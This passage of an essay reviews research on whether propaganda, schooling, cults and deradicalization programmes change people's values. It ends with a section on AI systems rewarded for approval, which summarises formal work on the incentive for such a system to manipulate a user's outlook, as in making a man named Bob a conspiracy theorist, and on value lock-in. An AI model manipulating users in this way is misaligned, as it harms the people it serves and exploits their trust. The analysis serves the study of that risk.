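The sample is also unusual. Only 18.6% of undergraduates answered the online survey. Cantoni and colleagues later approached 446 students who had not taken part, and 347 of them completed it on paper. The results for trust, markets and the environment were similar, but those for doubts about democracy and for political activity were quite different, so those two findings are the least secure. Students at Peking University had learned their textbooks better than most, but they have a reputation for liberal views, so the effect on other Chinese students could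 be smaller or larger.

### Radio and rallies in Germany

Propaganda aimed at adults has had more varied results. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses two sudden changes in what German radio broadcast. In 1929 the democratic government added political news that favoured its own side and kept the Nazis off the air. In January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations. Signal strength in each district depended on the distance to a transmitter, its power and the terrain, so the researchers could compare places with good and bad reception.

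"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of the 18.2% they actually won. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. Reception was not random, because engineers had placed the transmitters near large cities. But places that later had a strong signal had not voted unusually in 1928, before the broadcasts became political. A lasting difference between well-connected and remote districts also would not explain why the effect reversed when the broadcasts switched from opposing the Nazis to supporting them.

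Hitler's speeches seem to have mattered less than his control of the radio. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected data on his 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which had a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They matched areas he visited with similar areas he did not and compared how their votes changed. Most of the estimated effects on the Nazi vote were within one percentage point of zero.

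The exception was the second round of the 1932 presidential election. Campaigning lasted only six days, and Hitler flew to 21 events while his 84-year-old opponent, Paul von Hindenburg, stayed at home. The speeches gained Hitler one or two percentage points where he held rallies, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*.

Such comparisons miss any effect a speech had on the whole country, for example through newspaper reports. Other kinds of local propaganda may have worked better. *Going Viral* (2025) reports that Nazi marches through Hamburg raised support for the party on average, although some areas turned against it afterwards.

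None of this shows that voters acquired new values. A vote for the Nazis in 1933 could express hatred of Jews, but also fear of communism, hope of a job or a belief that Hitler would win anyway. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of new party memberships between February and May 1933 to radio. Many of these members may have learned from the broadcasts that the Nazis were now in charge and that membership would help their careers.

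The later years give better evidence about hatred. Adena and colleagues counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, which often followed denunciations by neighbours. On average, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger went with 22% more letters and 21% more deportations. The increase was much larger in cities where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death, almost 600 years earlier. In cities that had a Jewish community then but no attacks, a stronger signal went with 45% fewer letters and 28% fewer deportations.

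Adena and colleagues conclude that the broadcasts did more than tell people that persecution would go unpunished, because that message should never have reduced persecution. They think that listeners who recognized the propaganda as false came to distrust the regime. Deportations may also have fallen because some Jews in those cities, who could hear the radio too, understood the danger and emigrated sooner. The fall in letters is harder to explain this way, though there were fewer than two letters per city on average.

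### A reconciliation drama in Rwanda

Radio stations in Rwanda encouraged the genocide of 1994. Ten years later, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran a field experiment to test whether radio could also help repair relations between the groups. She randomly assigned communities to listen to one of two soap operas for a year. One was about two fictional villages in conflict, with characters who spoke out against violence and fell in love across the divide. The other was about health. People listened in groups, as Rwandans often do.

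Paluck reported in 2009 that the reconciliation drama had little effect on listeners' personal beliefs, such as whether they accepted its lessons about the causes of violence. It did change perceived norms, meaning people's ideas of what others around them do or approve of. Listeners became more accepting of the idea that people should allow marriage between groups, and more willing to disagree openly with others. The drama also changed behaviour. At the end of the year, the researchers gave each group a stereo and a set of tapes to share. Groups that had followed the health drama tended to hand them to a local official, while groups that had followed the reconciliation drama discussed the matter longer and more often decided to manage them together.

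A perceived norm is a belief about other people. Someone who thinks the neighbours now accept mixed marriages may stop warning their children against marrying into the other group, even if their own opinion hasn't changed and they care no more about that group than before. Behaviour can therefore change while a person's values and view of the world stay much the same. Psychologists who see behaviour change after a course or a campaign should ask participants what they think other people expect of them.

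Listeners also reported more empathy with other Rwandans, including prisoners and survivors of the genocide. This is the best candidate for a change in what they wanted for its own sake. But if the drama taught them that decent neighbours show empathy, they may have reported feeling it to follow that norm, the same reason they shared a stereo. The study also covered only a small number of communities.

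### East Germans after reunification

While Germany was divided, some 16 million people lived under communism for four decades and their relatives in the West lived under capitalism. In *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans' answers to 1997 and 2002 survey questions about who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are ill, old or unemployed. East Germans were considerably more likely to choose the state, even when the researchers allowed for their lower incomes. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

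The gap was also shrinking. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would disappear within 20 to 40 years, but they relied on two surveys five years apart, which are a weak basis for predicting the next 40 years. About a third of the convergence came from younger people replacing older people who had died, and the other two thirds came from people changing their minds. The antisemitism of Germans born in the 1930s, by contrast, was still visible after half a century.

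Propaganda was only one of many differences between the two states. East Germans had also grown used to guaranteed jobs and cheap childcare, and many lost their work after 1990, which would give anyone a reason to want help from the state. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann have shown that the future East already had a larger working class and more support for left-wing parties before the war, and that millions of people moved West before the Berlin Wall went up.

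Beliefs probably explain part of the difference. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were more likely to think that social conditions, rather than effort, determine how well people do in life. Two people who care equally about the poor will disagree about welfare if one thinks poverty is mostly bad luck. East Germans may also have valued equality more for its own sake, but the questions about financial security don't test this. A change in beliefs would explain the convergence fairly well, since life in a market economy gave people new evidence about what effort achieves and what private insurance can do.

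### Persuasion or a show of power

Some researchers doubt that propaganda usually persuades people. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) that a government can benefit from messages that hardly anyone believes. Filling every classroom and television channel with dull slogans takes money and organization, so it shows citizens that the state is strong enough to crush opposition. Huang surveyed Chinese university students and found that those who knew more of the state's political messages were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was stronger and were less willing to protest. In a later experiment, Huang found that crude propaganda worsened people's opinion of the government but still made them less willing to protest.

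The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are good at rejecting messages that conflict with what they already think, and that propaganda succeeds mainly when it gives them an excuse to say or do what they were already inclined to. The German evidence supports much of this. Antisemitic radio seems to have worked only in places where antisemitism was long established, and the Nazi school system produced the most fanatics in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

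But the studies of schooling do not fully fit either account. Someone who had only feared the Nazis had no reason to keep repeating their slogans in 1996, 51 years after the regime fell. The licence to express old prejudices had also lapsed, and open antisemitism could damage a German's reputation. The increase of about 4 percentage points in districts without antisemitic votes also suggests that some children learned a hatred that was not already common around them. However, Voigtländer and Voth counted districts where no antisemitic party had run a candidate as having no antisemitic votes. Some of those districts may have been quite prejudiced, which weakens this evidence.

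Students in China who used the new textbooks saw bribery as less common. A show of strength should make students think that officials are powerful, but it has no obvious tendency to make them think that officials are honest. Cantoni and colleagues' study deserves more weight than Huang's survey on whether political education can persuade, because students' province and year of entry decided which textbooks they read. Huang compared students who knew more propaganda with those who knew less, and the attentive students may have differed in other ways.

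Age probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Mercier's best examples of failed propaganda involve adults, who could compare the message with their own experience. A seven-year-old has heard few political arguments and usually trusts teachers. When a school is the first to tell a child what Jews are like, or how a government works, the child may have no earlier opinion that conflicts with the message. The same reasoning would apply to values that a child has not yet formed, although neither of these studies measured such values directly.

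### Concealed opinions

People under dictatorships often hide what they think, which makes surveys there hard to interpret. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. He argued that the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone because many citizens of communist countries had opposed their governments in private without knowing how many others did too.

A list experiment can reveal some of what people hide. Researchers show one group three harmless statements and ask each person only how many are true for them. A second group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government". If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.5, about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to reveal their own answer. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg tried this in China and reported in 2019 that support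 for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked people directly.

Cantoni and colleagues kept their survey confidential and avoided forbidden topics to encourage honest answers, and many students gave critical ones. About 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5, and more students gave the police a 2 than a 5. More cautious students, who were presumably the most likely to hide their views, did not show larger effects of the new books.

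Students hiding their views would distort the comparison only if concealment differed between those who used the old books and those who used the new ones. This could happen if the new books taught students what they ought to say. A student who has just studied a chapter on the lawfulness of Chinese government may trust officials no more than before, but realize more clearly that distrust is unwelcome. The critical answers show that some students spoke freely, but the new books could still have made others more cautious. Running the list experiment separately on students who had used each set of books would be a better test, though it would need many more participants, because comparing group averages is much less precise than asking people directly.

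In modern Germany, by contrast, people have good reason to hide antisemitism, so the true number of committed antisemites may be higher than Voigtländer and Voth found. If old people care less about giving offence, some of the gap between generations may reflect frankness rather than hatred. But people born in the 1920s, who should have been at least as frank as those born in the 1930s, were less than half as likely to give the most extreme answers. The wartime deaths of fanatical young men may explain part of that difference.

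Hiding an opinion for long enough may also change it. Someone who has to praise the party every week has a motive to start believing the praise, because otherwise they would feel like a liar or a coward. The captors who ran thought reform for prisoners in the 1950s counted on something similar. As fewer people disagree openly, children also hear the official view from parents who privately reject it. Both processes can happen even if the propaganda itself convinces no adults.

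## Cults and deradicalization programmes

The staff of a prison camp or the leaders of a closed religious group can control nearly everything a person hears and does for months. Even a dictatorship has less control over most people, because they go home to relatives who may doubt what they heard on the radio. If any persuasion changes terminal values, the kind used in prison camps and closed groups should, but it is also the kind researchers know least about. They can't randomly assign people to a sect or a terrorist group, and the people they interview often have strong reasons to excuse themselves or to please somebody.

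### Thought reform in Korea and China

In the early 1950s Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA publicist, popularized the word "brainwashing". He claimed that Chinese communists could use hypnosis, drugs and conditioning to turn a captive into a "human robot". The Chinese called their own method "thought reform". It combined group study, public criticism and repeated confessions.

Hunter's idea of brainwashing seemed to explain why American prisoners in the Korean War had signed false confessions and helped with propaganda. By one estimate, 15% of American army prisoners cooperated with their captors more than they should have. But at the end of the war only 21 Americans chose to stay with the communists, while more than 4,400 went home, so excessive cooperation was roughly thirty times as common as staying. Some of the 21 may have stayed because they expected punishment at home.

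The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners and concluded in *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) that the feared "brainwashing" was intensive indoctrination. He also thought it had achieved little for the effort the Chinese made, according to Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*. They add that the prisoners who accepted communist ideas, rather than merely complying under force, had already been somewhat sympathetic to them. The Chinese seem to have reached a similar judgement. *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, a doctoral dissertation on the camps, argues that by 1951 they had recognized that their ideological teaching was futile, and turned to methods such as making prisoners police one another.

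Civilians in Chinese prisons went through more thorough thought reform. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed 40 people who had experienced it, including Western missionaries, teachers and businessmen. Nearly all the Westerners had confessed in order to survive, but few had changed their convictions. Lifton described two apparent converts in detail, a missionary's daughter he called Miss Darrow and a Jesuit he called Father Simon. Both felt guilt easily, were unsure who they were, and tended to embrace or reject things completely. Father Simon had thrown himself into Catholicism, American know-how and Chinese life before communism.

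Lifton looked for the causes of conversion when he already knew who had converted, and many people who never convert also feel guilty about their parents. His sample was small, as was Schein's group of 15 American civilians who had been in Chinese prisons. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, points out both weaknesses but still relies on this research to argue that the methods mostly produced short-term compliance. The figures on prisoners who went home support that conclusion better than Lifton's case histories do. A prisoner who praises Mao to get enough food wants the same things as before, and has no reason to keep praising him once he is free.

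### From a workshop to two years in a religious movement

In the 1970s psychologists and worried parents applied the idea of brainwashing to new religious movements, which recruited thousands of young people without locking them up. The best known was the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. Its members, popularly called Moonies, gave up careers to sell flowers and hand out leaflets, and many married strangers whom Moon had chosen for them. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the movement.

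The British sociologist Eileen Barker studied how people joined the Unification Church. She had independent funding, and a complete list of British members let her choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. Barker recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011) that she followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years.

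The Spectator (1984), in a review of her book, gave more exact figures for a two-day workshop:

| Stage | Out of 1,000 people | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 900 (90%) |
| Full-time members two years later | 40 | 60 (60%) |

Many people dropped out before the workshop. Fewer than one in 200 of those who visited a centre were still members two years later, according to a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*. If 4% of people at a workshop stayed that long, at most about one visitor in eight went on to a workshop (0.5% / 4% = 12.5%).

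Around the same time, the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 104 people who attended the movement's workshops in the United States. Most left after the first weekend, and about 9% eventually joined. Barker and Galanter, working in different countries, both found that roughly nine in ten people did not join. Barker concluded from this that the movement's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible.

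Defenders of the brainwashing theory reasonably reply that no method works on everyone, and that 4% is impressive. A typical political advertisement changes votes by a percentage point or two among people who have to vote for someone anyway. After the weekend, one person in 25 spent two years working full-time for a movement they had hardly known before. The figures refute the claim that nobody could resist, but they are compatible with a powerful effect on a few people. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know what those few would have done if they had never met a recruiter.

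### People who were already looking

The few who joined had already stopped to talk to a stranger about God, visited a centre and given up a weekend, so they were not a random sample. Barker (2018) writes in *The Unification Church* that the movement offered young people something they felt, or could easily come to feel, was missing from their lives, and that its religious teaching attracted many of them. Her earlier research found that youthful idealism made people more receptive.

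Self-selection also appears in the sociologist Robert Wuthnow's early 1970s survey of the San Francisco area, which Anthony and Robbins describe. Among residents who had heard of unfamiliar religions, held liberal social views and were free of ties such as marriage or a settled career, about seven eighths were attracted to Eastern religious groups, and half had taken part in one. Among people at the other end of these scales, as few as 5% were attracted. Stress and dissatisfaction made little difference by themselves, which is evidence against the idea that recruiters prey on anyone in distress. However, the survey included yoga and Zen groups, and attending a yoga class is a much smaller step than joining a commune.

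People who join a cult may already hold the values it appeals to, so their conversion is weaker evidence that persuasion changed those values. Suppose a student has always wanted to serve God and make the world better, and planned to do so as a doctor. At a workshop she becomes convinced that Sun Myung Moon is the Messiah, so she leaves medical school and sells flowers for him. Her new belief is enough to explain this decision, and her terminal values need not have changed.

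### The dispute over brainwashing

Psychologists and psychiatrists have mostly supported the brainwashing theory, and sociologists have mostly rejected it. Margaret Singer, its best-known defender, wrote that thought reform usually gives a group "almost limitless control" over people for varying periods (Singer, in *The process of brainwashing*). She thought psychological pressure could replace physical confinement, which Schein considered so important that he included it in his definition of coercive persuasion.

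The two sides also used different witnesses. Supporters of the theory relied heavily on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, notes that deprogrammed members condemned their old movement more harshly than people who had left by themselves. Deprogrammers taught their captives that the movement had brainwashed them, so these witnesses may have learned that account after leaving. But people who left quietly may play down what happened, and current members have even more reason to do so.

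In 1986 Singer and five colleagues submitted the *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* to the American Psychological Association (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986). A board of the association rejected it in May 1987 for lack of scientific rigour, but also said it did not have enough information to take a position of its own. Critics of the theory often mention only the rejection.

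The sociologists were not neutral either. Several attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for, and their colleagues argued in print over whether they should. Kent and Lindquist (2020) argue in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* that political and ideological values influence which problems sociologists study and how they respond to rival theories. Their example is the long quarrel between Dick Anthony, one of the main critics of brainwashing theory, and the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki.

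Zablocki's version of the theory is harder to dismiss than Singer's. He thought movements used brainwashing to keep members, by making it emotionally very hard to leave, and that recruitment was a separate matter. The nine out of ten who never joined therefore don't count against his version. The 60% who left within two years are still a problem for it, but he could answer that the process takes longer or reaches only an inner circle.

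The most extreme case, Jonestown, is ambiguous evidence about whether persuasion changes terminal values. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at this settlement in the Guyanese jungle, most of them from cyanide. They had rehearsed the suicide several times. Some adults apparently drank the poison willingly, which would mean that they put loyalty to Jones or the group above their own lives and their children's. But nobody can say how many of the dead made a choice. Nearly 300 were under 17, adults poisoned the babies with syringes, and Barker reports that several people died from gunshots as they tried to escape.

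### A famous case of unshaken belief

For decades, textbooks have used a small flying-saucer group to show how far sect members will go to protect their convictions. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers the day before. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when neither the aliens nor the flood came, committed members believed more firmly than ever and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas. People who have given up a great deal for a belief can reduce this discomfort by persuading others that it is true.

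Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes and with UFO magazines of the period. The notes show that the group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date of the flood. Charles Laughead, a doctor who followed Martin, had written to magazines, and others had pressed visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the chosen. The book describes these earlier efforts as brief and half-hearted.

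The researchers also interfered. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and Riecken encouraged this. On the night the aliens failed to come, he criticized her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge," Laughead told him, adding that he could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin brightened, and then wrote the famous message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to cancel the flood.

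The new message did not last long. By Christmas Day, another paid observer saw no recruitment. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a spaceship to pick her up, and the group soon dissolved. Kelly infers partly from members' later silence about the prophecy that they had abandoned it, and silence is weaker evidence than a denial. But the original claim that belief grew stronger is no longer credible. Studies of other groups whose prophecies failed had mostly found that enthusiasm declined.

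Martin and the Laugheads gave up a specific prediction that events had contradicted, but they went on believing in aliens and psychic messages, an outlook that no single event could contradict. Martin later gathered new followers under another name. Hundreds of laboratory experiments have tested cognitive dissonance, so the theory does not depend on this one case. But when 39 laboratories repeated one of its standard experiments, in a project that David Vaidis and colleagues published in 2024, the results did not support the main prediction.

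### A randomized trial of religious teaching

None of these cases has a proper comparison group, but a trial of far gentler teaching in the Philippines does. A Christian charity ran lessons for very poor households, and the economists Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan randomly chose which communities would receive its evangelical Protestant lessons on values and theology. These lessons ran for half an hour a week for 15 weeks. The economists analysed results for 6,276 households.

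Six months after the lessons ended, people in the households that had received them were more religious and earned more, but were no more satisfied with their lives. *Randomizing Religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2018) reports that thirty months after the lessons ended, the difference in how intensely they felt and practised their religion had disappeared, but they were still less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant.

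The change in how much religion mattered to people faded, but their membership of a group lasted. The part that faded was the closest to a change in terminal values. A Catholic who becomes a Protestant still worships the same God, and may attend the new church because her friends do. How long a switch lasts can be a poor guide to how deeply the person has changed, because company can keep people in a church after their enthusiasm fades.

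### What changes in a convert

In 1999 the psychologist Raymond Paloutzian, with James Richardson and Lewis Rambo, reviewed research on whether religious conversion changes personality. They concluded that conversion has little effect on basic traits, such as how sociable or anxious a person is, but can greatly change a person's goals, feelings, attitudes, identity and sense of what life is for.

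Goals are close to terminal values, so this may be the best evidence in the literature that adults can come to want something new. But much of it comes from converts' own accounts. Barker notes that these become more selective with time, and many churches teach new members to describe their earlier lives as empty. Converts' new goals may also be instrumental. Someone who serves the poor to get into heaven, for example, has a new belief about heaven but already wanted happiness before converting.

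If people served others only to reach heaven, they should stop when they no longer expect to go there. Nathan DeWall, Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who had left religion fell between religious people and those who had never been religious on several measures, including helping others. Some of what religion had taught them seems to have persisted after they lost their beliefs, as one would expect if a means had become an end. But most had probably grown up religious, so the result is better evidence about childhood upbringing than about adult conversion. They may also have differed from people who were never religious in other ways.

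### Giving up violence and giving up convictions

Governments that hold convicted or suspected terrorists have tried to reverse this kind of commitment. Their programmes can aim for disengagement, which means giving up violence, or deradicalization, which means giving up the convictions that supported it. The psychologist John Horgan interviewed former members of armed groups and found that many had disengaged without deradicalizing.

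In Northern Ireland, most members of the Irish Republican Army stopped fighting in the 1990s, but few stopped wanting a united Ireland. Violence had been a means to that end, and many came to think elections would serve it better. This was a great success in preventing bombings, but it is not evidence that the peace process changed anybody's terminal values.

The most thorough evaluation of a deradicalization programme comes from Sri Lanka. In May 2009 the army defeated the Tamil Tigers, who had fought for a separate Tamil state since 1983 and often used suicide bombers. More than 11,000 former members entered government camps, most of them without trial. The programme offered them schooling, job training, counselling, sport, religious activities and contact with their families.

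David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues published the evaluation in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2018). They asked detainees about their support for armed struggle and about feelings such as shame and insignificance, and repeated the questions later. A comparison group in another centre received only a minimal version of the programme. After a year, extremism had fallen in the full-programme group but not in the comparison group. In another study, former Tigers who had been through the programme and gone home expressed less extreme views than other Tamils in their communities.

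Nobody assigned detainees to the two versions at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Everyone in the camps also knew that the army was deciding when to release them, and those in the full programme had heard more about which answers it wanted. Interviewing people after their release reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the security forces kept watching former Tigers. Their neighbours had less reason to be careful, which could explain why they sounded more extreme. The war was also over and the Tigers' leader was dead, so anyone could conclude that armed struggle was hopeless and still want a Tamil state.

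Kruglanski's own theory gives another reason not to count this as a change of terminal values. He holds that people join violent movements largely because they want to matter, and that a trade, a family or a respected place in the community can satisfy the same want. In the Sri Lankan data, detainees whose feelings of insignificance declined also tended to become less extreme. If the theory is right, the programme left this underlying want unchanged and worked by offering another way to satisfy it.

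### Reoffending figures and false compliance

The evidence for most other programmes is much weaker. In 2021 Irina Jugl, Friedrich Lösel and colleagues searched about 14,000 reports and found only nine evaluations that had a comparison group and measured extremist attitudes or behaviour. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in the desired direction, but several of the programmes worked with ordinary young people rather than convicted terrorists. In 2024 James Lewis, Sarah Marsden and colleagues reviewed programmes that assign each participant a case worker, a common approach in Europe. They found 47 studies of how these programmes operate, but none rigorous enough to show whether the programmes work.

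Governments prefer to quote reoffending rates, which are usually low with or without a programme. Thomas Renard counted 557 people convicted of terrorism in Belgium since 1990 and found that fewer than 5% had returned to terrorist activity. If a programme halved the rate from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 people in the programme and 900 outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more people than many countries have ever convicted of terrorism. Governments may also choose the least dangerous prisoners for a programme, and some reoffending goes undetected. Saudi Arabia long reported excellent results, but its 2009 list of 85 most-wanted men included 11 who had completed its programme.

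Prisoners also learn what the staff want to hear, so an evaluator who interviews them cannot easily tell whether their attitudes have changed. Usman Khan took a deradicalization course in a British prison, and people who worked with him regarded him as a success. In November 2019, less than a year after his release, he killed two people in London at a conference on the education of prisoners. His release had been automatic, so he had not needed to convince a parole board. Prisoners have a stronger incentive to pretend when their release depends on apparent change, as it did for Lifton's prisoners.

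### Sacred values

Some commitments seem to resist both pressure and reward. Psychologists call a value sacred when a person refuses to trade it for any amount of money or other material benefit. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published experiments on such values with about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students. They identified people who said that their side should never compromise on an issue such as the land or the refugees' right to return, whatever the benefit. Each participant then read one version of a peace deal, which contained the compromise alone, the compromise plus money or other material help, or the compromise plus a painful symbolic concession by the other side.

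People who held the issue sacred reacted with more anger and more support for violence when money was added to the compromise, although the money made it an objectively better deal. Adding the symbolic concession reduced both. Apparently the money made the deal look like a bribe, while a concession that was painful for the enemy showed respect. The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured reactions in a single sitting, so the result does not show that an insulting offer strengthens a value for years.

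Sacred values, which people refuse to trade away, are not always terminal values, which people want for their own sake. A settler may refuse every offer for the land because he thinks God forbids him to give it up, so his refusal rests on a belief. Sacred values can also be recent. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2010 that a small minority of Iranians already treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred and reacted angrily to deals that offered money for it. Since people are not born with an attachment to nuclear programmes, something in this minority's recent surroundings, perhaps official speeches about national dignity, must have made the programme sacred to them.

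People's willingness to act for a sacred value can change more easily than the value itself. In 2019 Nafees Hamid and colleagues reported an experiment with 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported a violent Islamist group. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various causes, some of which they held sacred, and then saw ratings attributed to others in their community. When these others seemed less willing, the men tended to lower their own ratings. Nobody had argued against the causes, and the men presumably valued them as much as before.

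Thirty people is a very small sample, and people can easily change their rating on a scale without changing their views. But the result resembles the effect of the Rwandan radio drama, which changed listeners' ideas of what others approved of while hardly changing their own beliefs. Changing someone's opinion of what their friends would do may be enough to prevent violence.

### Argument or company

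Recruiters and deradicalization programmes both use arguments and surround people with new company. In the early 1960s, John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed the Unification Church's first American missionaries. They found that people usually joined after becoming close to members while having few strong ties outside the group, and that some became friends with members well before they accepted the doctrine. Laughead's remark about burning his bridges fits this. By December 1954 he had lost his job and been ridiculed in the newspapers, and the few people who still respected him shared his belief that a spaceship was coming.

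Barker reports that members kidnapped for deprogramming often returned to the movement more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents. The deprogrammers had plenty of arguments, but they destroyed a relationship with the parents that might have helped the person leave, and most members would probably have left without deprogramming.

Still, friendship can't be the whole explanation, because everybody at a workshop received the same smiles and attention, and nine out of ten went home. Some of those who stayed found that the teaching made sense, as Barker's idealists did. This suggests that people have to find the message at least acceptable, and that the company they keep then determines whether they act on it and for how long. In the Philippines, the lessons ran for only 15 weeks, and the change that lasted was the one a congregation could sustain.

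No study has properly separated the effect of debate from that of practical and social support. Even the Philippine lessons came with a local pastor and an invitation to a church. A deradicalization programme could separate the two at little extra cost by offering job training and family visits to every participant, and religious or political debate to a randomly chosen half. If the two groups did not differ in private years later, after the authorities had stopped monitoring them, governments could stop paying for the debate.

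Children born into a movement show how much the wider surroundings matter. Barker found that a large majority of the first group of children born to Unification Church members had left the church, though they had heard its teaching from birth, far longer than anyone at a weekend workshop. German children of the 1930s heard the Nazi message for fewer years, yet some still repeated it half a century later. The German children heard it in a country where almost no one could safely disagree, while Western children of Unification Church members grew up among neighbours who nearly all thought their parents were wrong.

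## What this means for AI systems rewarded for approval or well-being

Advertisers, propagandists and sect leaders set out to change people, but an AI system can change them without anyone intending it, because developers often reward systems for approval, such as a thumbs-up, a high rating or another hour of use. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system tries different behaviours, and training strengthens those that earn more reward. If people give more approval after they have changed in some way, training will strengthen the behaviours that cause that change.

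### The influence incentive

A system has an influence incentive when it can score higher by changing a person than by serving the person as they are. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. Standard reinforcement learning models use a single reward function, a fixed rule that scores each outcome. In the paper's model, the rule depends on the person's "cognitive state", or outlook, which can change at every step, partly because of what the system does. The same person can therefore score the same event differently a month later.

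A system that maximizes approval as people give it is trying to make this sum as large as possible:

(step 1, scored by the outlook at step 1) + (step 2, scored by the outlook at step 2) + …

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob's original outlook gives the conspiracy theories a score of −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each further helping at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original outlook. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. Over H steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories earns

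−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

A system's horizon is the number of steps it takes into account. Influencing Bob loses 100 points over one step, breaks even over two, and gains 100 points over three. A system with a three-step horizon therefore influences him, even though he objected at the start.

The later gain can be small. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a change in outlook is permanent and leads to a higher average score than the system could get without it, the change becomes worthwhile over a long enough horizon. For example, if a system loses 100 points of approval once by changing someone and then gains one extra point per conversation, it recovers the loss after 100 conversations, or a little over three months of daily conversations.

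A short horizon doesn't remove the problem, because some kinds of influence earn reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the website less later. A system that maximizes only its next reward will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it.

### Scoring by the original outlook

One possible remedy is to score everything by the outlook Bob had at the start, so that the system gains nothing from his later enthusiasm. This works well if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them when the system learns what he wants, it will keep supplying them. If he then recovers by chance, the system scores highest by drawing him back in. This is value lock-in, in which a system holds people to the values they had at one moment. Asking Bob again later may not help, because by then the system has kept his values the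 same.

Scoring outcomes by a person's original outlook can also lead the person to abandon it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, so an assistant that serves it encourages him to start. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 at every step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original scores.

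### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| What the system maximizes | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment, by the outlook at that moment | It pays to create an outlook that approves more |
| Approval of everything, by the final outlook | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Approval of everything, by the original outlook | Lock-in, or a miserable poet |
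| Approval by the outlooks the person would have had without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| Approval at each moment, but with no effect on how the outlook develops | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| Approval at the next step only | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Approval by one outlook chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
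| Only what every possible outlook prefers to inaction | Often nothing qualifies |

Recommender systems that maximize clicks come close to scoring each moment by the person's outlook at that moment. In standard chatbot training, people compare finished answers, which is closer to scoring every moment by the person's final outlook. In Bob's case that objective is even worse, because it favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist even when the system plans only one step ahead.

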